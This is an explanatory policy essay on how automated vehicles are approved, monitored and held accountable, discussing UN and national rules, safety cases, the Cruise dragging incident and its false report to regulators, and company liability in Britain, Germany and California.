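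A track test can show how far to trust a simulator. Suppose the shuttle's developer simulates 100,000 pedestrians stepping out, and the shuttle always stops with at least a metre to spare. Assessors could repeat 20 of these cases on a track. If the real shuttle needs 0.2 metres more to stop than the simulated one, the simulations still support the claim that it stops in time. If it needs 1.3 metres more, assessors can no longer accept any simulated stop with a margin of less than 1.3 metres.

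The UN rules allow but do not require countries to run such confirmatory tests. The rules on simulators are much more detailed, and in places cover the qualifications of the people who work on the simulation tools. The Alliance finds this excessive and wants assessors to concentrate on whether the simulator's results are reliable. That seems fair, since 20 runs on a track would reveal more about a simulator than its engineers' qualifications would.

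A developer that overlooks a hazard will also fail to test for it, so it is important that assessors can ask for more evidence. In April 2026 the engineering society SAE proposed guidance that would let assessors name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request further tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). An assessor who noticed that all 600 shuttle runs took place on a dry track could then ask for some in the rain.

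In September, British officials listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors, as well as instructions that match no requirement. They asked whether the assessment chapter should be kept, changed or removed (GlobalAutoRegs).

Japan has raised a deeper problem about "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. In the shuttle's argument, noticing the pedestrian and braking are separate steps, each of which the company can test. An end-to-end system may have no separate step for noticing the pedestrian. The company could still measure how far the shuttle travels before it stops, but it would be harder to explain a late stop or predict the next one. Japan has proposed identifying the problems first, and only then deciding whether such systems need their own requirements.

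### What the rules leave without numbers

The UN texts state many requirements without numbers, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause" a collision and that the system must comply with traffic rules. Sidley points out that the global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. The Alliance lists other gaps in the draft it reviewed, which did not specify how many test scenarios are sufficient, how often auditors must return, what qualifications they need or how long an authority may take to decide.

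The older UN rules on automated lane keeping set numbers for their modelled drivers, but only for three situations on a motorway. Nobody could set such numbers for every situation on every kind of road, and any attempt would leave out situations the drafters had not imagined.

The European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggested a single number for overall safety, one death per 10 million hours of operation, as an indication of acceptable risk. To show by driving that it meets this target, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. A thousand vehicles running 12 hours a day would take nearly seven years to drive that long. So even a company with a precise target has to rely on an argument before launch, and the number is more useful for checking that argument afterwards.

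Numbers are more practical for smaller claims. The rules could require every company to state its assumed reaction time, braking rate and shortest line of sight, without prescribing the values. An assessor could then compare the figures for ten companies' shuttles and ask why one company assumes twice as much grip on a wet road as the others.

### The human driver inside the new method

The UN rules replace the driving test with a safety case but keep the human driver as a benchmark. An automated system must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver." This can seem contradictory, because regulators who have decided that a machine can have some of a person's abilities without the others might be expected to stop measuring it against a person.

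The shuttle example shows why the two requirements work better together. Suppose the company never noticed the problem with wet roads, and a pedestrian steps out 9 metres ahead of the shuttle at 12 mph. The shuttle hits the pedestrian at about 4 mph. A person driving at the same speed, with the same brakes and a reaction time of one second, would hit the pedestrian at about 8 mph. The shuttle does better than the person, but its risk is still unreasonable, because a 10 mph limit on wet days would have prevented the collision and delayed passengers by only a few seconds.

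The human benchmark makes sense as a minimum standard. People already accept the risk of sharing roads with careful drivers, so the benchmark helps define "unreasonable" risk. A government would also struggle to defend approving a machine that drives worse than a careful person. But the benchmark helps little with failures that a single human driver cannot have, such as a hundred cars stopping at once. For those, the safety case has to rely on the requirement about unreasonable risk.

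The weakness is that manufacturers have considerable freedom to choose the human standard their vehicles are judged against. Wording proposed for the guidance in July describes the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would be asked to explain how they apply it, including how they allow for differences between countries. They could use a model of a reference driver, like those that UN rules and Waymo already use, or an approach based on good driving behaviour, with no presumption that either is better. A company could reasonably choose the approach that suits its evidence, but it could also choose the one that makes its system look better.

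Under mutual recognition, one lenient authority could open the market in every country that applies the regulation. At a meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to an authority that only receives an approval from abroad. The British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A small country may therefore have to rely on a judgement that it has no staff to check. However, a UN approval covers only the vehicle, and national law still determines whether an automated vehicle may operate on the country's roads.

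### Who reads the safety case?

When NHTSA asked for comments on the draft global regulation in early 2026, Consumer Reports welcomed much of it but made two objections. First, it said that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria, because American manufacturers need to know what they are certifying and NHTSA needs a way to check. Second, it called a safety case without independent review an "unreviewed self-attestation", which leaves the manufacturer alone to decide whether its vehicle is safe enough for public roads. Consumer Reports suggested that NHTSA either evaluate the claims itself or require independent experts to verify them.

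The industry agrees with the first objection. The Alliance thinks the benchmark cannot currently be measured and wants NHTSA to develop metrics based on driving scenarios. Until then, it would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, which it calls more workable and easier to defend in court. But that standard, like "competent and careful", has no numerical threshold. Manufacturers probably favor it because, in American law, officials mostly decide what is unreasonable after the vehicles are on the road.

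The two sides disagree on independent review. The Alliance supports safety cases but says that reviewing them before launch amounts to type approval, which NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the staff to carry out. It adds that no country yet has enough expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the rules call for. It proposes that NHTSA instead require the documents and audit them, while putting most of its effort into monitoring vehicles on the road. If the rules do require an independent reviewer, the Alliance says the reviewer should be allowed to come from inside the company, provided they are organisationally separate from the developers.

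The history of safety cases supports Consumer Reports' worry but also shows that a reviewer's approval doesn't remove it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A public review found that the aircraft's safety case, prepared by its manufacturer, BAE Systems, was full of errors and had missed the hazards behind the fire. The people who worked on it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because of its long record. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, also failed to scrutinize the safety case adequately.

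So the reviewer needs the time and the incentive to look for defeaters, and the power to delay the launch. The Alliance is right that agencies lack the expertise for this, but that is a reason to develop it, starting with the riskiest deployments. A driverless truck on a motorway deserves a longer review than a 12 mph shuttle.

Another remedy is to let more people read the document. The Alliance opposes broad disclosure because a safety case reveals design choices and years of engineering work. It also fears that injured people's lawyers would obtain the analysis and present it in court as an admission. That fear is understandable, since a candid safety case lists the ways the product could kill someone. If candour can be used against them in court, companies will write vaguer safety cases. But the Alliance accepts that redacted public versions may sometimes be appropriate. Even a redacted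 version of the shuttle's argument would let a local resident point out that vans park on that corner every morning.

### Reports from the road

After launch, the company must check whether the assumptions in its safety case were true. Under the UN rules, it must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the operational design domain, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications among the reportable events.

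These duties cover more than crashes. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would also treat "systematic or repeated deviations" from the driving requirements as reportable failures. These requirements include obeying traffic rules, so a developer would have to report a fleet that kept passing stopped school buses, even if no vehicle hit a child.

The threshold for reporting injuries is also broad. The Alliance complains that it depends on whether somebody needed "medical attention", which could include getting a bandage at a pharmacy. It also argues that needing a tow is a poor sign of a crash's severity, because minor damage to a sensor can leave an automated car unable to drive. The complaint about towing is persuasive, but minor injuries are more useful to know about than tows, since they are much more common than deaths and may reveal a fault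 sooner.

Events without any injury could reveal it sooner still. A study that the European Commission submitted in October tested warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. It scored how well each measure separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A regulator could ask a fleet's operator how often its vehicles follow too closely, before any of them crash. It would still have to learn whether close following predicts crashes as well for quick-reacting machines as it does for people.

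The guidance does not fully address cars that stop in a bad place. In July its drafters removed provisions about the chosen stopping place from an example of a failure to reach a safe state. They left the question of what to do when that place contributes to a later collision until the next phase. This matters because robotaxis have stopped in the middle of Wuhan's ring road.

To reconstruct any of these events, investigators need to know what the automated system was doing. The required data storage system records when somebody switches the automated system on or off and when it begins a fallback manoeuvre. It also records the automated system's braking and signalling, which TRL, a British transport research company, says can help show how the vehicle responded as a situation developed. The older event data recorder is separate and captures the physical details of a crash. The storage system's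 data must be available through a standard interface, so investigators would not need the manufacturer's own tools to read it.

The Alliance objects that the draft gives "authorized entities" access without defining who they are. The draft should define them, because a record of when and where a private car drove itself is also a record of its owner's movements.

### Europe, China and the United States

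The same shuttle would meet different obstacles in the three largest markets.

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | An authority approves the vehicle type | The vehicle must meet a mandatory national standard | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle itself |
| Rules for automated driving | EU regulation of 2022, amended in March 2026 | GB 44721:2026 | No federal safety standard for the driving itself |
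| State in December 2026 | In force, with UN Regulation No. 185 to follow | Published, but not yet in effect | Voluntary guidance under revision |

In the EU, the company would have to convince an approval authority before selling the shuttle. The 2022 regulation suits the shuttle because it covers fully automated vehicles on predefined routes. The European Commission amended it through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adopted on 3 March 2026. National authorities also run their own tests, which are a firmer check than the optional tests in the UN rules. An expert group has written guidance to make the authorities' practices more alike. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published the latest addition to that guidance, which covers these tests and how to describe the operational design domain. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to incorporate Regulation No. 185 into its own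 rules soon after its adoption, and to require it for selling vehicles at Level 3 and above.

China's standard for cars, buses and trucks at Levels 3 and 4, published on 30 July 2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028 (GlobalAutoRegs). China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national rules followed the draft global regulation but added more detailed provisions. For example, if the user of a Level 3 car doesn't take over, the car must be able to change lanes as part of its minimal risk manoeuvre, so being able to brake to a halt where it is isn't enough. Such specific requirements are easier for an inspector to test, and they stop companies from choosing the easiest interpretation. But, as with a published driving test, a company may design for the listed manoeuvres and neglect the rest.

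In the United States, the shuttle's manufacturer would certify that the vehicle met the ordinary federal standards, such as those on brakes and crash protection, or apply for an exemption. No federal official would have to review the company's argument about wet roads, although a state such as California might demand a safety case. If the shuttle hit a pedestrian in the rain, the company would probably have to report the crash under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The agency could then open a defect investigation and push for a recall if it found an unreasonable risk.

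This system has worked reasonably well for faults that show up quickly across a fleet, as Waymo's school-bus and flooding recalls did. But it leads to a decision only after vehicles are on public roads, and it depends on what companies have to report. Consumer Reports wants crash reports to include the miles driven with the automated driving system engaged, whether the vehicle had left its operational design domain and whether a remote assistant was involved. The Alliance wants any new duties to match the existing ones, so that companies don't have to report the same crash twice in different forms. NHTSA could satisfy both by adding the missing items to the form that companies already fill in.

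Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the UN text into its regulations, even though the country helped to draft it. Federal safety standards have to be objective, and "competent and careful" isn't. The Alliance suggests putting safety cases in an ordinary record-keeping regulation, where that requirement doesn't apply. The SELF DRIVE Act would require safety cases by statute, but it has not passed.

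For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July it asked for comments on possible chapters, including safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and emergency crews, and it plans to accept them until 31 July 2027. A new UN group meets in The Hague from 7 December to start the second phase of drafting. Its topics include remote assistance, lost connections and end-to-end AI, and its proposals are due by January 2029.

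## Who answers for the driving when no person is at the wheel?

A safety case is of little use unless regulators can hold somebody to it. In ordinary traffic, the driver is held responsible. In California, police can now send a notice to a robotaxi's manufacturer in place of a ticket, but the notice carries no fine or points. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the fine and points.

### Why punishment works on drivers

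Suppose a driver reaches a red light on an empty street at midnight. Running it would save 40 seconds, but it might lead to a fine, points, a higher insurance premium and some embarrassment. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the size of the penalty, so a modest fine can change behaviour if a camera catches nearly everyone. Points make the threat grow with each offence. In Britain, a driver with nine points is usually one speeding offence away from a ban. A ban also protects other people, even if the driver learns nothing from it.

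Penalties do not deter software. A program that runs red lights because of a fault will keep running them however many tickets the police write. Penalties can influence only the people able to change the program or take the cars off the road.

Those people may treat small fines as a running cost. According to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), the company's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 by 19 July 2026. The fleet was growing, so the figures don't show whether each car parked worse, but the fines didn't stop the total from rising. At about $115 a ticket, this year's tickets cost Waymo about $72,000 a month. Even if only a third of its California rides took place in San Francisco, the tickets would cost about 14 cents a ride.

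Fines for moving violations could be just as easy to absorb. A fleet that illegally passed 31 stopped school buses a week would pay about $1,550 a week if police noticed one pass in ten and each fine was $500. That wouldn't cover one engineer's pay. A state suspension of Waymo's service in California would be much harder to ignore, because the company would lose about 357,000 rides a week, or roughly $7 million at $20 a ride.

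A suspension is far too harsh for one illegal U-turn, though, and the state mostly needs the company to fix the problem. A spokesman for the California DMV told the Miami Herald that notices go to the manufacturer because it is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". The DMV reviews each incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company has to fix. This is a reasonable way to handle a first mistake, but it is less convincing for a tenth unless the company expects a penalty.

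Automated cars could also make it almost certain that traffic violations are caught. Smith and two co-authors have written about optimal traffic enforcement when technology can detect nearly every violation. A robotaxi already records its own speed and position, so a state could require the company to report every red light its cars run, and a small penalty for each might then be enough. But a company that pays for every violation it reports has an incentive not to look for them. Much larger penalties for unreported violations would reduce that incentive, but only if the state could sometimes check the company's records itself.

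### Companies as drivers

Treating the software itself as the driver, as NHTSA's lawyers did in 2016, leaves nobody to pay a fine or a judgment. In his slide presentation *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company*, Smith says that "Companies drive automated vehicles."

He means this literally. A company can act only through others, and a robotaxi company acts through machine agents (the hardware and software) and human agents (such as remote assistants). The law has long treated other companies this way. When a railway's signalman sends a train down the wrong line, the passengers can sue the railway without having to decide whether the signalman or the signal was running the trains.

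For this to work, the state has to know which company it is dealing with. Smith proposes a legal role called the "automated driving provider", similar to one in a 2019 model state law he helped draft. A company would identify itself to the state as the provider and represent that its vehicle can comply with the vehicle code. The company would then be the legal driver from when automated operation starts until a human driver intentionally ends it.

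Because of the word "intentionally," a user would not become the driver just because a Level 3 car handed back control with a chime, and a passenger would not become the driver by bumping the steering wheel. Someone who deliberately took over would become the driver again and could get a ticket as usual.

### What makes a company trustworthy

If companies are the drivers, regulators need a way to judge them before crashes happen. Smith's three comparisons (with a person, with a similar system and with the last system that failed) apply only after something goes wrong. Before a system is allowed onto the road, Smith would ask for reasonable confidence that its developer deserves the public's trust.

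In his account, a trustworthy company first explains what it is doing, why it thinks this is reasonably safe and why anyone should believe it. It promises to market only what it believes to be safe, to be candid about limits and failures, and to make things right when it fails. It keeps these promises for as long as the product is in use, which includes managing the public's expectations and repairing harm promptly, fully and openly.

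These things are hard to score, so Smith advises regulators to watch for early breaches. His examples are hyperbolic claims, misrepresented evidence, neglected updates, abuse of the litigation process and confidential settlements forced on victims. He asks why people who can't believe a company when it calls its system "full self driving" should believe it when it calls the system safe.

Regulators have to decide before a system has driven the millions of miles that would prove its safety directly, and almost everything they can examine by then, including the safety case, comes from the company. Smith therefore considers the company's trustworthiness the best available proxy for the safety of its technology. He also compares safety to a marriage rather than a wedding, because the company will keep changing the software long after its approval.

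### Objections to relying on trust

An honest company can be wrong, because its engineers may believe that their system recognises children behind parked cars but have tested it badly. If a company is trustworthy, its evidence is probably what it says it is, but somebody still has to check whether that evidence is good enough. Smith's proposal allows for this, since he wants regulators to question the safety case, but a regulator short of engineers might be tempted to judge how the company behaves and skip technical checks such as braking tests.

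Regulators can also detect a bad company much more easily than they can certify a good one. Suppose that one developer in ten would hide safety problems, that regulators catch such a company misleading them in 30% of years, and that an honest company appears to have misled them in 2% of years. After one apparent breach, the chance that the company is a bad one rises from 10% to about 63%. After a year without one, it falls only to about 7%. On these invented figures, an apparent breach is much stronger evidence than a clean year, which supports Smith's advice to look for breaches. A new company therefore can't earn much confidence just by having done nothing wrong yet.

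Judgements of trust are also open to favouritism, because an official could call a disliked company untrustworthy and a favoured one candid on the same facts. Waymo's record in the past year would support either description. Smith credits it with publicly explaining what went wrong in the San Francisco blackout, but criticises it for describing a power cut in part of one city as though it were a huge disaster. Waymo also played down November's freeway incursions, in which the DMV had found a recurring pattern. Regulators' decisions would be easier to defend if they were based on specific false statements rather than on a company's tone.

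Several firms may be involved with one vehicle. In Austin, a passenger can book a Waymo through Uber and ride in a car built by Jaguar and driven by Waymo's software, while Uber manages the cleaning and charging. Smith's provider rule makes clear who is responsible if it requires exactly one company to come forward before the car may run. Without such a rule, responsibility is harder to assign. Federal law defines a "manufacturer" as someone who makes, assembles or imports vehicles or equipment. Smith warns that under a narrow reading of the SELF DRIVE Act, automated vehicles might reach the road without any manufacturer subject to its framework. A broad reading could shield many other firms from state regulation.

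The registered provider could also be a subsidiary with few assets, or it could go out of business. A bankrupt robotaxi company's cars would stop running. But if a privately owned car lasted ten years longer than its provider, it would have no legal driver, and the only safe rule would be to switch off the automated system.

### The crash in San Francisco

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is the best test of these ideas. In August 2023, California's utilities commission allowed it to charge for rides all over San Francisco at any hour. Within days, its cars froze at intersections, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, explains that at the time the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It preferred to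 negotiate, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in the city centre and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching about 7 mph, before it stopped. She survived with serious injuries.

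The car moved a second time because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over out of traffic. That is sensible after a scrape with another car. Engineers from the consultancy Exponent later reviewed the crash and found that the woman's legs were in view of a camera on the left of the car throughout. The software briefly detected them but never tracked them as part of a person.

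Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million driverless miles by then, so at those rates the chance of such a crash was between 5% and 39%. A good record up to 1 October would therefore have been weak evidence that the cars didn't have this fault. Smith thinks regulators have to rely on the company's honesty in this situation.

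### What regulators were not shown

By the next day, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Some of them met state and federal officials that day with a video of the crash. According to the DMV, the footage it saw ended with the first stop, and nobody mentioned that the car had moved again. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise also gave journalists a video that showed the human driver's part in the crash but left out its own car's second movement.

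Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reached a more charitable conclusion. It found that staff had meant to play the whole video and let it "speak for itself", and that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The firm did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators in those meetings, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Even by this account, people who knew that their car had dragged a woman along the street did not mention it in a meeting about the crash.

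Cruise's written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty, and the utilities commission had fined Cruise $112,500.

The three penalties come to about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the fines alone would have mattered little. Losing permission to operate did far more damage. On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, partly on the ground that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed nine other executives in December.

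Cruise never got its California driverless permits back. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand, and kept the technology for Super Cruise, its driver assistance system. Cruise had also been losing billions of dollars a year, so the permit suspension was probably not the only reason GM stopped funding it.

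Assessing Cruise's trustworthiness would not have predicted the crash. The complaints about the company in August 2023 concerned cars that blocked streets, which was no evidence that it would mislead anyone. But the breach of trust was an excellent reason to act afterwards, because the DMV could no longer be sure what else was missing from the data it relied on. Cruise might well have kept its permits, at least with restrictions, if someone had played the video to the end and explained it.

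Pony.ai lost its California permit without any such deception. One of its test cars hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in October 2021, after rounding errors made the system shut down. According to the California State Assembly briefing, NHTSA accepted that the company had repaired the fault immediately in all three affected cars. The DMV still stopped Pony.ai's driverless testing, and by late 2022 had allowed it back only with a safety driver. California had the same blunt penalty for a rounding error as for a concealed injury, which gave companies less reason to be candid.

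### Criminal liability for the driving itself

Prosecutors charged Cruise over its false report but not over the dragging, just as prosecutors in Arizona did not charge Uber over Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. Crimes such as manslaughter are hard to prove in these cases because they usually depend on what one person knew or carelessly ignored, while a software mistake may come from hundreds of small decisions, none of them bad enough to be a crime. Misreporting is much easier to prove because a prosecutor only has to compare what employees knew with what the company wrote.

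That leaves a gap, since a company might be reckless with its software but honest about it. Legislators could fill the gap by making it a crime to keep cars on the road after learning of a serious danger. Prosecutors would then need to prove what managers knew and when, which company emails can sometimes show, but wouldn't have to prove criminal intent in the software.

### Britain, Germany and California

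Three places have gone further than most in saying who is responsible for a car with nobody driving it.

| | Britain | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main responsible party | Authorised company, plus a licensed operator if nobody on board is in charge | The vehicle's holder, who must provide a technical supervisor | The manufacturer that holds the permit |
| Action after bad driving | Orders to comply or make amends, fines, suspension or withdrawal | Fines, or loss of the approvals the vehicle needs | Notices without fines, operating limits, suspension or revocation |
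| Status in December 2026 | Act passed in 2024, full scheme due in the second half of 2027 | In force since July 2021 | Notices in use since 1 July 2026 |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised vehicle to have a company that is responsible for how it drives. The company must be of "good repute", in good financial standing and capable of doing the job. Britain has long applied similar tests to firms that run buses and lorries, so Smith's idea of judging the company has precedent there. If a vehicle without a user-in-charge carries passengers, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown.

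When an authorised car runs a red light, the Act treats this as an infraction by the vehicle, and the regulator pursues the company over it. The regulator can order the company to change something or put right the harm, fine it, or suspend the authorisation. Giving false safety information or withholding safety information is a crime, and senior managers can also be prosecuted for it. A company that acted in Britain as Cruise did would therefore risk the prosecution of its executives as well as its shareholders' money.

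The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what happened, without assigning blame. Aviation investigators have worked this way for decades, because people speak more freely to an investigator who isn't building a case against them. Nobody yet knows how well any of this will work on the road.

German law requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre remotely. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. If the vehicle can't continue, it proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The vehicle's holder, usually the company that runs the service, must make sure that someone qualified does the job and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor.

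The advantage is that police always have a person to call who has real power over the car. The risk is that the supervisor becomes another moral crumple zone, blamed for a manoeuvre that the software proposed and the supervisor had only a few seconds and a poor camera view to assess before approving. Requiring the holder's insurance to cover the supervisor protects them from financial liability but not from a criminal charge.

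### How California has used its notices

California is the only one of the three where thousands of driverless cars carry passengers every day, so its scheme should provide the best evidence. A notice must confirm that the automated system was engaged and give the alleged violation, the licence plate, and the time and place. According to the California State Assembly briefing, the DMV can then ask the company for video of the stop and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering. Traffic courts usually learn less than this about a human driver.

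It is unclear whether officers will write the notices. SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, commented on the draft rules together with the city's police and fire departments. It pointed out that the notices replace fines and points, and asked that they be as easy to issue as an ordinary ticket. The draft form relied heavily on written description but left little room for it. An officer who found somebody in the driving seat might not be able to tell whether that person or the system had been driving when the offence happened.

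SFMTA also wanted companies to send the DMV a monthly list of citations from speed and red-light cameras. This is a good idea because cameras catch more violations than officers do.

The state does not appear to have published a count of notices since July, so outsiders can't tell how many the police have issued. News reports of the DMV's strongest action so far, the freeway order against Waymo, do not mention notices. But the order shows how much the new powers have changed the department's options. By June 2026 the DMV had acted formally against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, since it began to allow automated vehicles.

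The DMV's 11 November order applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Tests with a trained person behind the wheel can continue. The public did not learn of the order until 17 November, Potter reports. Passengers might reasonably have wanted to know sooner that the state considered the company's freeway driving an imminent hazard.

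### Access to the data

Companies can't be held responsible for driving that nobody outside them can reconstruct. Smith notes that in the Florida Autopilot case, Tesla did not acknowledge having a copy of the missing crash data on its servers until an independent expert had recovered the data from the car. Victims with a less determined expert would have lost that evidence.

California has closed some of the information gap for regulators. Until this year, a company with a deployment permit had to send its crash reports to NHTSA but not to the DMV. It must now send them to the DMV, even if the federal government drops its own requirement. Companies must also report every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to drive or retrieve it. They must include how many minutes the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the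 same company got stuck at the same time. After a blackout like the one in December 2025, officials would no longer have to piece this together from social media.

These reports go to officials, but an injured cyclist needs the recording of their own crash. A simple rule would require the company to preserve all data from any crash with an injury and give the injured person a readable copy within, say, 30 days. The company would lose little, since a court would probably order it to hand over the same recording later.

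Access has to be limited because a robotaxi's cameras film everyone it passes. Smith warns that governments can get information from companies that would otherwise require a warrant. Companies say they don't automatically hand it over, but he thinks the law, not company policy, should protect the public. These worries apply much more to footage of who walked past a clinic than to data about how the car drove.

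### Arbitration

An injured passenger who has the data may still be unable to use it in open court, because robotaxi companies' terms can send claims to private arbitration. Smith calls forced arbitration a betrayal of the public's trust. It hides patterns of failure, particularly when the contract also bars class actions. States can do little about it because the Supreme Court has interpreted federal arbitration law as overriding their attempts to restrict it.

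The harm is greatest for people who can't drive. Someone who dislikes the terms can take their own car, but a blind passenger may not have that choice. Discrimination is already common in ordinary ride-hailing. In one survey that Smith cites, 60% of blind and low-vision people who mainly used such services reported discrimination.

Arbitration is usually defended as cheaper and quicker than a lawsuit. That deserves some weight, since a passenger with a broken wrist may not be able to afford a product liability case. It is a reason to offer arbitration after the crash, when the passenger can compare it with going to court. Smith accepts that a trustworthy company might arbitrate if the process is voluntary, transparent and open to review. Congress could require this. In 2022 it let victims of sexual assault and harassment out of forced arbitration, in a law the House passed by 335 votes to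 97.

### Somebody to serve and the power to stop a fleet

A lawsuit or police notice has to reach a particular company at its address. Under the California DMV memo, an officer who hasn't stopped the car can send the notice to the address in the company's plan for dealing with emergency crews. Some states require carmakers to register so that people can serve legal papers on them. Smith asks whether a state could still require this specifically of automated-vehicle companies if the SELF DRIVE Act passed, since the bill protects only general consumer laws.

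California's new rules require permits for remote drivers and assistants, but SFMTA objected that the draft no longer required remote drivers to be in the state. An officer at a crash scene in San Francisco can give a breath test to somebody in the driver's seat, but not to a person who was steering the car from another country. If the company is the legal driver, it remains responsible in either case, but the police still lose the breath-test evidence unless the law requires the company to test its staff after a crash.

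A state's power to stop a fleet ends at its border. Outside California, Waymo's freeway pause in November was voluntary, and a less cautious company might have kept using freeways until each state acted. NHTSA can act nationally, mainly through recalls, but Smith told senators that its automated-driving team was smaller than the staff of a single McDonald's.
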